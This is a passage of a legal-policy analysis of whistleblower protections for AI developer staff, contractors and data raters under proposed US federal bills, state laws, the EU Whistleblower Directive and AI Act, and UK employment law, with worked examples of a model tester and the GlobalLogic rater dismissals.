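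Unlike SB 53, the bill has no threshold for computing power, revenue or casualties. It applies to almost any business, so it could protect both a nurse at a hospital that uses a faulty diagnostic model and the researcher who trained the model. It also covers former employees and independent contractors. It excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map navigation. A company might argue that this exclusion covers a popular chatbot, but it would be hard to argue that it covers the underlying model.

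Under the bill, workers could report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or act. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, the bill does not specify that the agency must be federal, so a state attorney general would probably count. The bill would not protect disclosures to journalists or the public.

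Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the National Employment Law Project, endorsed the bill in 2025, according to Senator Grassley's office. They wrote to the chairman of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which must consider the bill first. The bill had not reached a vote by August 2026.

### Complaints, deadlines and remedies

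As under Sarbanes-Oxley, a worker would first file a complaint with the Department of Labor. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, the worker could generally sue in federal court and request a jury trial.

The filing deadline may be the bill's worst practical flaw. For complaints to the department, the bill borrows the 90-day deadline of an aviation whistleblower statute. Sarbanes-Oxley once had the same deadline, and many employees lost cases under it before Congress doubled it to 180 days.

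The bill sets much longer time limits, but only for the later court case. A worker could not sue more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after learning the important facts, and in no circumstances after ten years. It is unclear what the ten-year limit adds if a claim already ends after six. A worker who missed the 90-day deadline for complaints would probably never reach court, because the bill allows a lawsuit only after the department has failed to decide a complaint. A dismissed researcher who had heard about the six-year limit could easily miss the earlier deadline. Congress could prevent this by amending the bill to give workers longer to file complaints.

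A worker who won would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the back pay owed, with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. The department or the court could add any other appropriate remedy. Sarbanes-Oxley does not double back pay. Doubling would add $400,000 for a researcher who had lost that much in salary, but much less for someone who quickly found a similar job.

Workers could not waive these rights by contract, and companies could not use arbitration agreements to keep them from seeking relief under the bill. This would help AI employees whose contracts send disputes to private arbitration, where the public might never hear about them.

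### The attempt to use the defence bill

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, filed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as legislation it must pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also say the amendment extended protection to contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered them.

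The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists the proposal as amendment 6115, which the Senate ordered "to lie on the table". This means that senators had not rejected the amendment and could call it up later. It was one of many amendments to the defence bill. Senators were still filing them on July 13, when the numbering in the Congressional Record had reached 6650.

No available source shows whether the Senate voted on amendment 6115 or whether a final defence bill included its text. If this Congress passes neither the amendment nor the original bill before it ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their proposal.

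### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft meant to gather comments before they introduce a bill. Section 113 copies much of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, including its list of disclosure recipients, complaint procedure, double back pay and ban on forced arbitration.

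The draft differs from the earlier bill mainly in what workers could report. It defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law or regulations related to AI. This definition omits failures to respond to danger, and the draft drops security vulnerabilities altogether, even though Obernolte also sponsored the House version of the earlier bill.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the lack of effective whistleblower protection a serious defect. He reads the draft as protecting only people who report violations of federal law, and argues that this adds little because state laws, including California's, already protect them.

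For reports of lawbreaking, the draft Great American AI Act would add double back pay and override arbitration agreements. It would matter more in states with weak whistleblower laws. It would also create new federal violations for workers to report. For example, a large frontier developer would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an employee could report the company for ignoring its own framework. These duties would expire after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but the whistleblower section has no end date.

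Besides reports of AI violations, section 113 protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of federal civil service law, which complicates Bullock's reading. One of those paragraphs lists the disclosures that civil servants may make, including warnings of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If the draft extends this list to private workers, it does protect warnings about dangers that break no law.

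It is hard to predict whether a court would accept that argument. The paragraphs were written for civil servants, so the reference might cover only civil servants. But section 113 is aimed at employers engaged in commerce, so the extra words would have almost no effect on that reading, and courts try to avoid such results. The broader reading has a different problem. The civil service list also includes gross mismanagement and gross waste of funds, so employees of almost any American business could report these under a law about AI.

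The sponsors probably did not intend anything so sweeping. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office describes the protection as covering reports of "a violation of federal AI law". A worker would therefore be wise to assume that Bullock is right. The sponsors could settle the matter by restoring the earlier bill's danger standard, and Bullock writes that Trahan's office has signalled it might be willing to fix the section.

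The proposal was still a draft when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about it on August 20, and it is unclear whether the sponsors have revised it since. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers expected opposition from industry and members of Congress to stop it in committee or in the House.

### Whether the draft would displace state protections

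The draft's preemption clause would bar states for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development includes training a model, evaluating it and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. The clause would not affect generally applicable state laws, state common-law remedies, or rules about what happens after a model is deployed.

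The general whistleblower statutes of California, New York and Illinois should therefore survive, as should lawsuits over dismissals that violate public policy. The effect on whistleblower provisions in state AI laws is less clear, particularly for SB 53's protection of covered employees who report catastrophic risks.

The sponsors seem to expect federal rules to replace these provisions. In a document quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of all three states, and included whistleblower protection among the standards that belong at the federal level. DLA Piper also thinks the clause could preempt the three laws. SB 53's whistleblower provisions apply only to frontier developers, so California could not easily defend them as a law of general applicability.

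But a ban on retaliation regulates how a company treats its staff, not how it develops a model. The draft's examples of development are technical work and deployment decisions, and firing someone is neither. A developer can obey SB 53's retaliation ban without changing how it trains or tests its models. A court could therefore strike down SB 53's transparency rules and leave its whistleblower provisions in force.

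Bullock expects courts to consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California restriction on meat sales because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law reserved to the federal government. This approach would put many state AI laws at risk, including some framed as regulating only deployment. But it could help whistleblower provisions, because a ban on retaliation does not in effect regulate how models are built.

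The draft's wording better supports the argument that these provisions would survive. But a developer could use the sponsors' statements to contest that argument, and a dismissed employee might wait years to learn whether the provisions still apply.

The consequences could be worst in California. If the draft displaced SB 53's provisions and protected only reports of lawbreaking, a safety researcher there could lose the right to report a catastrophic but lawful risk without gaining any new protection. Workers in New York and Illinois would still have general laws that protect warnings about danger. California could respond by extending its general statute, which the clause would not affect, to cover such warnings.

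Obernolte and Trahan argue that protections should not depend on a person's zip code. This is a good argument for a federal whistleblower law, but not for replacing a state protection with a weaker one. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. Bullock thinks the draft contains the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but would do more harm than good unless the sponsors narrow the preemption clause. An explicit exception for state whistleblower laws would preserve stronger state protections without giving up the rest of the compromise.

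### What both proposals leave out

Sayidali and colleagues support new federal protection but find three gaps in the proposals. One is that the bills help people challenge a gag clause only after they have spoken. A March report from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that broad NDAs discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are unenforceable.

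They recommend a rule like the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which makes the gag clause itself a violation. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, including one with an $18 million penalty, but companies still write such agreements despite the rule. An AI version would also need an agency to enforce it, and neither proposal names one. Still, penalizing the clause itself would help employees who never sue.

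They also want an explicit ban on taking away equity in retaliation. The existing wording may already cover this, since both texts prohibit discrimination "in any other manner" in the terms of employment or post-employment. A court could easily treat cancelling vested shares as a violation. Excluding a former employee from a share sale is a harder case because the company may have kept the right to choose who can sell. A court might also consider the value of shares in a private company too speculative.

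Sayidali and colleagues think one sentence naming equity clawbacks as retaliation would remove the uncertainty. It should mention exclusion from share sales as well.

Neither proposal would stop a developer from punishing outside researchers it does not pay by cutting off their access to its models. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to remove access, but worry that companies could use the same terms against people who find something inconvenient. They point out that the SEC's whistleblower programme has rewarded outsiders for years. A reward would not restore a researcher's access, though, so Congress would need a separate rule for that.

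### The tester under each proposal

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably protect the tester in Bullock and Arnold's example, who told a government agency that a newly released model could attack critical infrastructure. The test results make the danger specific, and releasing the model with safeguards that staff considered easy to bypass looks like a failure to respond appropriately. The tester would not have to predict 50 casualties, identify a broken law or tell a supervisor first. The company could argue that its safeguards were adequate, but the tester would need only a reasonable belief that they were not. Amendment 6115 would presumably protect the tester too.

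The tester could still lose protection by reporting to the wrong agency. The bill protects reports to regulatory and law enforcement agencies. An obvious place to send an alarming result is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, but it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Bullock describes as nonregulatory. The tester would be safer going to the Attorney General or a member of Congress. The Great American AI Act would give the centre regulatory powers, so reports to it should then be protected.

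Under that draft, the tester's protection would depend much more on what the company had done wrong:

| What the company did | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Published false test results | Probably protected | Probably protected, if the tester reasonably believed this broke federal law |
| Broke its own published safety framework | Protected if this left a serious danger unaddressed | Protected at a large frontier developer |
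| Followed its framework and said nothing about the tests | Protected if the tester reasonably believed its response was inadequate | Doubtful |
| Left a state-of-the-art model open to theft | Protected | Protected only if the tester reasonably believed this broke federal law |

The draft is slightly better for a tester who can show that a large developer ignored its framework but cannot show how serious the resulting danger is. If the company followed a weak framework and said nothing about the tests, the tester would have to persuade a court that the draft's reference to civil service law covers private workers, an argument on which few lawyers would advise risking a job.

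## Protections in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union and the United Kingdom have general whistleblower laws that cover most private employers, including the European offices of American AI developers. In the United States, a worker at a private company has to find a statute that fits the industry, the state and the subject of the report. The EU's law protects reports of lawbreaking, and British law also protects warnings of danger when nobody has broken the law.

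### How the EU directive works

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets the EU's minimum level of whistleblower protection. Member states must pass their own laws to implement it, and they may go further. A dismissed worker therefore normally sues under national law, such as that of France or Ireland.

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, public health, consumer protection, privacy and network security. A breach can be an unlawful act, or one that follows the wording of the rules but defeats their purpose. A company that split up a training run only to stay under a regulatory threshold might have committed the second kind of breach.

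Workers can report reasonable suspicions, attempts to conceal a breach, and breaches that are very likely to happen. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe, when they report, that the information is true and falls within the directive's scope. As in American law, they do not lose protection if they make a reasonable mistake. The directive covers employees, former employees, job applicants, the self-employed and suppliers' staff. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of the report.

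Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel that keeps the whistleblower's identity confidential. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, have an impartial person or department follow it up, and tell the whistleblower what they are doing about it within another three months. National authorities must run their own channels with similar deadlines, but they can take up to six months to respond in justified cases.

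The EU Whistleblower Directive requires governments to encourage workers to report internally first if the company can deal with the problem and the worker sees no risk of retaliation. But workers may go straight to an authority, and the directive protects them either way. Paul Somers lost his Dodd-Frank case in the United States because he had told only his managers, which would not have disqualified him from protection under the directive.

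### When a worker can go public

Article 15 of the directive covers disclosures to the press in limited circumstances, which the American laws protecting private-sector AI staff generally do not. A worker can go public after reporting to an authority, with or without telling the company first, if nobody takes appropriate action within the deadline.

A worker can also go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage. They can do the same if they have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, perhaps because the authority is colluding with the company.

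An AI worker who waited three or six months for an authority to respond might find that the company had already released its next model. The exception for danger could be more useful. If a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that can help people make weapons, this looks like a risk of irreversible damage because the developer cannot take the weights back. However, the worker must still be reporting a breach, and a court may later decide that the grounds for skipping the authorities were not reasonable. The worker may then have no protection after the information is already public.

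### Proof and penalties

The directive's biggest advantage over American law may be its burden of proof. A worker only has to show that they made a report and then suffered a detriment. The court then presumes retaliation unless the employer proves that it had "duly justified grounds" for its action. American workers usually have to show first that the report contributed to the employer's decision.

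The directive prohibits retaliation such as threats, bad performance reviews, blacklisting and refusals to renew a temporary contract. It also prohibits financial loss as retaliation, which should cover cancelled shares, although it does not mention equity by name. Workers must be able to seek temporary relief while their case is pending and full compensation if they win. No contract, including an agreement to use private arbitration, can waive these rights. The directive also shields workers from liability for revealing confidential information, including trade secrets, if they reasonably believed this was necessary to expose a breach.

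Each country sets its own penalties for employers who retaliate and for people who knowingly report false information. These penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but they vary widely. Germany's whistleblower law allows fines for retaliation of up to €50,000 for an individual and €500,000 for a company, while Spain's allows fines of up to €1 million. In Ireland, penalising a whistleblower is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The fines would do little to deter a leading AI developer, but the threat of prison might well deter a manager.

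### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, is not on the directive's original list. Article 87 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them.

This protection began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission held that, until then, AI workers were protected only if their concern also involved a field such as product safety or privacy, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). AIWI disagreed, arguing in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the directive already covered the Act because the Act is a product-safety law. The disagreement still matters to anyone who lost their job for reporting a breach before that date.

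The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change Article 87 or the date it takes effect, but it did change what workers can report. It postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. An engineer who finds today that a hiring tool would fail these rules could argue that a breach is very likely to occur, but the company could reply that it still has a year to fix the tool.

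Since 2 December 2026, the amendments have also prohibited companies from marketing AI systems intended to produce intimate images of real people without their consent, or systems that foreseeably do so because they lack reasonable safeguards. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material.

For staff at frontier developers, the most important duties are those on general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. These have applied since August 2025, and the amendments did not postpone them. Providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

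The directive protects only reports of breaches, but these duties make that limit less restrictive. A company that fails to mitigate a serious risk from an advanced model may be breaking the law, so an employee who warns about the danger can often report a breach too. The employee does not need to predict 50 casualties or have a job that involves assessing catastrophic risk.

The Act's duties generally concern models placed on the EU market, so they are harder to apply to models that a company keeps for its own use. The insiders who told Axios that their employers' strongest unreleased models were unsafe might not have had a breach of the Act to report.

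Some countries' whistleblower statutes list the EU laws they cover, and lists written before the AI Act may omit it. The Act is a regulation, so Article 87 applies in every member state without national legislation, and courts should treat the Act as covered even where a list omits it. Until they do, an employer could use the omission to prolong a case.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened a whistleblower channel called the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* on 24 November 2025. AIWI, which gave limited advice on the channel's policies, calls it the first in the world dedicated to AI. People can use it if they have a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose models or an AI system the office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026)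 lists employees, contractors, shareholders and board members among those eligible.

The July amendments extended the AI Office's authority to AI systems inside the largest online platforms, including Instagram and YouTube, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. An engineer working on a platform's recommendation system should therefore also be able to use the tool.

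Whistleblowers do not have to give their names. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents, and use a secure inbox to answer the office's questions anonymously. According to AIWI, three designated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. Even so, the company may guess the source if only a few colleagues had seen the evidence.

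The office confirms that it has received a report within seven working days. Within 14 working days, it tells the whistleblower whether it has the authority to handle the case. It gives feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

Workers need to choose the right form because the AI Office's two other channels require a name and contact details. One is for general complaints about AI systems, and the other is for businesses that build products on another company's model. In the business channel, the company named in the complaint can get access to the file when it defends itself.

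Under the directive, people who report to an EU body have the same protection as those who report to a national authority. It is less clear whether the directive would protect a worker who went public after the AI Office failed to act, because the deadlines in Article 15 refer to the rules for national authorities. A court would probably treat the AI Office like a national authority. In a July 2025 statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for AI models recommended a dedicated AI Office channel with the same rights as national ones, including options for public disclosure.

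Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An insider's report could help the office decide what to ask for and notice what a company has left out of its reply.

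The Commission does not appear to have published figures on how many people have used the tool or what happened to their reports. AIWI considers the confidentiality rules promising but says it cannot verify how they work in practice.

### What the Code of Practice asks of companies

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that deals with whistleblowing.

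In that chapter, companies commit to promoting "a healthy risk culture". The chapter gives examples of what would indicate one. A company might tell its workers about its whistleblower policy every year and make it easy to find, perhaps by publishing it. Staff might say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. The company might also refrain from retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true.

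The last example is broader than the directive in one respect, because it covers information about risks whether or not anyone has broken the law. But these are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a company could omit one or more of them and still argue that its risk culture was healthy. xAI's lack of a public whistleblower policy probably does not by itself breach the code. Punishing someone for warning the AI Office would be much harder to reconcile with a healthy risk culture.

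A signatory does not face a fine solely for breaking the code. When the European Commission enforces the Act, however, it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, according to its *General FAQ*. A signatory that ignored its commitments could no longer rely on them to prove compliance, and the Commission could investigate whether it had broken the Act itself, which can lead to a fine. Companies that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means and may receive more requests for information. A signatory can withdraw at any time but must still comply with the Act.

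Dismissed workers therefore cannot sue simply because their employer broke the code, and would still need to rely on the directive or national law. But they could use the code as evidence, since a company that skipped a safety measure it had promised would find it harder to claim that it had properly mitigated the risk.

### The United Kingdom

Britain left the EU before member states had to implement the directive, and it relies instead on whistleblowing provisions that Parliament added in 1998 to the Employment Rights Act 1996. They cover workers in England, Wales and Scotland who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include crimes, breaches of legal duties and danger to "the health or safety of any individual". The danger need not result from a breach of the law, and it may arise outside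 the UK.

This standard is close to the American one of substantial and specific danger, but it may not protect people who warn of unlikely catastrophes. The Act covers dangers that have happened, are happening or are "likely" to happen. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not, though it was considering the Act's provision on breaches of legal duties. An AI researcher who thinks a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster could struggle to meet that test. The researcher could argue that releasing the model endangers people now, just as a faulty brake endangers a driver before any crash. That is the better reading of the Act, but a tribunal might not accept it.

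EU law may handle such a case better. Although it requires a breach, a company can breach its duty to mitigate a systemic risk even if the disaster is not probable.

What a British worker has to show depends on who receives the disclosure. Disclosures to the employer have the fewest requirements. The worker can also go to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator the government has named for the subject, but must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. Disclosures to anyone else, including journalists, must also be reasonable in the circumstances and not made for personal gain. The worker must normally have already raised the matter with the employer or a prescribed person, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The Act relaxes this last requirement for exceptionally serious failures.

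Britain has no dedicated regulator for advanced AI, so AI workers have no obvious prescribed person to report to. The Information Commissioner can take reports of personal data misuse, for example, but that does not help someone worried about cyberattacks. The government's AI Security Institute has the expertise to assess such a warning, but it tests models and does not regulate companies.

The Act voids any part of an agreement that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. OpenAI's old exit agreements therefore could not have stopped a former employee in London from making one. Their ban on criticism would still have covered other statements, so the Act would not have protected a former employee who criticised the company's strategy on a podcast.

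Under British law, a dismissal is automatically unfair if whistleblowing was the main reason for it, and a tribunal can award unlimited compensation. For lesser punishments, the worker wins if the disclosure had more than a trivial influence on the employer. Dismissed employees can ask a tribunal to continue their contract and pay until the hearing, but they must apply within seven days. British law is weaker than the EU directive on two points. It does not generally require companies to have a reporting channel, and employees who have not worked long enough to claim ordinary unfair dismissal usually have to prove why they were fired.

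Most recent British reforms and proposals are not specific to AI. The Employment Rights Act 2025 adds sexual harassment to the subjects workers can report and provides for extending the usual deadline for tribunal claims from three months to six. Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, has repeatedly introduced bills to create an independent Office of the Whistleblower. The office could give AI staff somewhere to report concerns, though it would need technical experts to judge their reports. Making the AI Security Institute a prescribed person would be a quicker improvement, because ministers could do it by order without a new Act.

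### The tester in Europe

Suppose the tester in Bullock and Arnold's example, whose employer ignored and misdescribed the cyberattack results, works in Dublin for an American developer. If the model is one of the advanced models the AI Act covers, the tester has reasonable grounds to believe that the company failed to mitigate a systemic risk. Giving the AI Office the same false account of the results would be a further breach. The company could argue that tens of millions of dollars in damage is too little to count as systemic, but an attack on critical infrastructure could endanger people as well as property.

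The tester could go directly to the AI Office. If the company then dismissed the tester, it would have to prove that it had a good reason. This would be true even though the company has its headquarters in the United States, and even if the employment contract were under Californian law, because EU rules generally preserve the mandatory protections of the country where an employee works.

AIWI says that people outside the EU, such as a colleague in San Francisco with the same evidence, can use the AI Office's tool but get no EU protection from retaliation. American law might not protect the colleague either, because California's general statute does not cover breaches of EU law and SB 53 does not protect reports to foreign authorities. The colleague would be safer reporting the facts to a qualifying American agency first, and could also ask a lawyer whether the SEC's whistleblower programme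 applies.

In London, the tester could rely on the danger itself and would be well protected for telling a manager, even if the employer was American and had trained the model in California. The test result would help show that harm was likely. If the manager ignored the warning, the tester would have no obvious regulator to tell. A disclosure to the AI Security Institute could still qualify, because the tester had already told the employer, but a tribunal would have to agree that making it was reasonable.

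## Contractors and data workers

The tester in the earlier examples was an employee. Many people who test and train AI models are self-employed or work for a supplier rather than the company that built the model. Two testers could find the same flaw and have very different rights because an agency pays one of them.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, developers often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Developers also hire contractors for long engagements and management roles. Some of these contractors will know as much about a model's dangers as any employee.

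A much larger group rates and labels the data that developers use to train models. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes raters who grade and rewrite the answers of Google's AI products, write instructions for training those products, and teach them to filter out violent and abusive material. Google does not publish the number of these workers. A union organiser estimated that there might be as many as 12,000, spread across seven to ten suppliers.

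One of those suppliers is GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that had about 1,400 raters working on Google projects in May 2025. It hired some of them through staffing agencies, which took a cut that left those raters with about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages. If an agency worker saw a model give dangerous advice, both the agency and GlobalLogic would be between that worker and the Google engineers who could fix it.

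### Punishment without a dismissal

A company can punish a contractor without firing them by ending an assignment early, declining to renew a contract, offering fewer tasks or closing the account through which a freelancer gets work. GlobalLogic's raters sometimes learned that they had lost their jobs only when their logins stopped working on a Monday morning.

These methods make retaliation hard to prove. Short contracts end routinely, and a company can often say truthfully that a project was finishing. A contract's existing end date also makes it easier for the company to prove that it would have made the same decision if the worker had not reported anything.

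The developer can also drop the supplier, so a supplier that fears losing a large contract has a reason to silence its own staff, even if the developer never asks it to. In 2023, the Alphabet Workers Union accused Google of illegally ending the work of most of its Google Help team while the team was trying to unionise. Fortune's *Union accuses Google of retaliating against workers for organizing* (2023) reports that the proposed bargaining unit had 118 writers, designers and launch coordinators, whom Google hired through the consultancy Accenture, and that more than 70% of them learned that July that they would lose their jobs. Some had worked on the quality of answers from Google's chatbot.

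### The GlobalLogic dismissals

Ricardo Levario, a former schoolteacher, was one of GlobalLogic's first 25 "super raters", who are paid more than other raters and usually have advanced degrees. On January 21, 2025, he and other union members used the company's social channels to send about 1,800 colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic banned workers from using those channels during working hours. A manager told staff they could still chat about films and pets, but that money and benefits were not appropriate subjects.

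The next day, Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 on Monday morning, and Levario had lost his job by 1 p.m. He said the company accused him of breaking its policy on social spaces, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. A second rater, Michael Bailey, recorded a disciplinary meeting about his efforts to "rally the troops" and shared the audio in a private chat for union members. GlobalLogic fired him after one of its team leaders found the recording.

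The union took the dispute over pay discussions and Levario's dismissal to the National Labor Relations Board that February (Eidelson, 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*). GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google replied that "these individuals are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet" and that Hitachi was responsible for their working conditions.

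Google's reply raises the question of joint employment, or whether two companies can both be a worker's employer. In January 2025, the Board ruled that Google was a joint employer of another group of contractors, but a court nullified that decision in April. By then the Board could not decide cases, because President Trump had dismissed a member and left it without a quorum. It regained a quorum after the Senate confirmed two new members in December 2025. Neither man's complaint appears to have led to a published ruling.

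The timing of Levario's dismissal makes it look like retaliation. But GlobalLogic also laid off hundreds of raters in early 2025, and no hearing has tested its reasons.

Workers in other countries face the same argument about who employs them. OpenAI's suppliers paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to identify violent and abusive content, according to a 2023 *Time* investigation cited by Fraizer. Workers who moderated content for Meta through one of those suppliers sued Meta after losing their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was a foreign company that did not trade there. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024 and let the case continue, but it did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong.

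### Complaints about work and warnings about models

These disputes mainly concern pay, working conditions and the right to organise. Levario and Bailey did not warn that Google's models were dangerous, so their cases are little help in predicting how a court would treat a rater who did.

The National Labor Relations Act protects a supplier's employees when they act together over their working conditions, but it does not cover independent contractors. A rater who reports that a chatbot gives instructions for making a nerve agent would have to rely on a whistleblower law for protection, because the report is not about working conditions.

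Some complaints concern both working conditions and the quality of a safety filter. GlobalLogic, for example, expected its content moderators to be 97% accurate while forbidding them to ask each other too many questions. Moderators might object that they could not judge difficult cases properly under those rules. Labour law could protect them if they raised this together as a problem with their workload, but a single moderator who took the same concern to a regulator would probably have to rely on whistleblower law.

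### When a contractor is an employee in California

California's Labor Code, including both its general whistleblower statute and SB 53's whistleblower provisions, protects only employees. However, a company cannot settle the matter by calling someone a contractor. Since 2020, the code has presumed that a person who provides labour for pay is an employee, unless the hiring company proves all of the following:

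- the worker is free from its control and direction, both under the contract and in practice;
- the work is outside the usual course of its business;
- the worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

The ABC test determines whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that contractors who work full time for one company on long contracts might be able to argue that they are employees. They would have a good case if they used the developer's systems, followed its test plans and had no other clients.

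The second condition could help even a tester with several clients. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and it is hard to manage that risk without testing. This weakens the argument a developer might make that its business is building models and that it buys in testing as a factory might buy in inspections. Rating a model's answers to improve them looks even more like part of the business. However, the code exempts some genuine contracts between businesses, and courts judge those under an older test that depends mainly on how much control the hiring company has.

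Data workers are already using the test in wage disputes. In a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in December 2024, a worker accused the data-labelling company Scale AI of misclassifying its labellers as contractors. Scale said it would defend itself. A ruling that such workers are employees would also give them whistleblower rights, but a freelancer deciding today whether to report something cannot know how a court would classify them.

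People on a supplier's payroll usually do not have this problem because they are already employees. California's general statute protects reports of lawbreaking and does not limit them to lawbreaking by the employer. If a supplier fired a rater for telling the state attorney general about a developer's false safety statements, the rater should have a claim against the supplier. To sue the developer as well, the rater would have to show that the developer was also their employer.

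SB 53's separate right to report a catastrophic danger is much less useful to contractors and data workers. The law bans frontier developers from retaliating against their covered employees, and selling services to a frontier developer does not make a labelling company a frontier developer.

### New York and Illinois

New York's section 740 defines "employee" to include "natural persons employed as independent contractors" whose work furthers a company's business and who are not themselves employers. A self-employed red-teamer therefore qualifies without passing California's test, although one who hires an assistant may not qualify.

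A worker on a supplier's payroll may be less protected than a freelancer, because Section 740 protects reports about a practice "of the employer" and the dangerous practice is the developer's, not the supplier's. The worker could argue that the statute defines an employee as anyone who performs services for pay under an employer's control and direction. If the developer's engineers set the tasks and checked the results, the developer might also count as an employer.

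Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has used a test similar to California's since January 2025. A worker is an employee unless they are free from the company's control, have an independently established business, and do work that is either outside the company's usual business or away from all its premises. A company can more easily exclude people who label data at home because they work away from its premises, but it must still satisfy the other two conditions. As in New York, the report must concern the employer's own conduct. The whistleblower protections in the state's new AI law are also for employees.

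### Federal law and Lawson v. FMR

Sarbanes-Oxley is more useful to a supplier's staff than its text might suggest. It bars a listed company, or any "contractor, subcontractor, or agent" of one, from retaliating against "an employee". For years it was unclear whether "an employee" meant only an employee of the listed company.

In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of a public company's private contractors. (The case is unrelated to California's *Lawson v. PPG*.) Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. Lawson said she faced retaliation after questioning accounting methods that she believed overstated expenses, and Zang said he lost his job after pointing out errors in a draft SEC filing. The funds were subject to the Act but, like most mutual funds, had no employees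 of their own. If the Act had not covered contractors' employees, nobody in the mutual fund industry with inside knowledge could have used it.

Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, warned that this could let a babysitter sue a parent who worked for a listed company. The majority thought such cases unlikely and left the ruling's outer limits for later cases. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research*, decided the same year, a federal court in Pennsylvania refused to apply the ruling to an employee who said his own company was overbilling a listed client. The court thought the Act concerned fraud by listed companies against their shareholders, not fraud against the companies.

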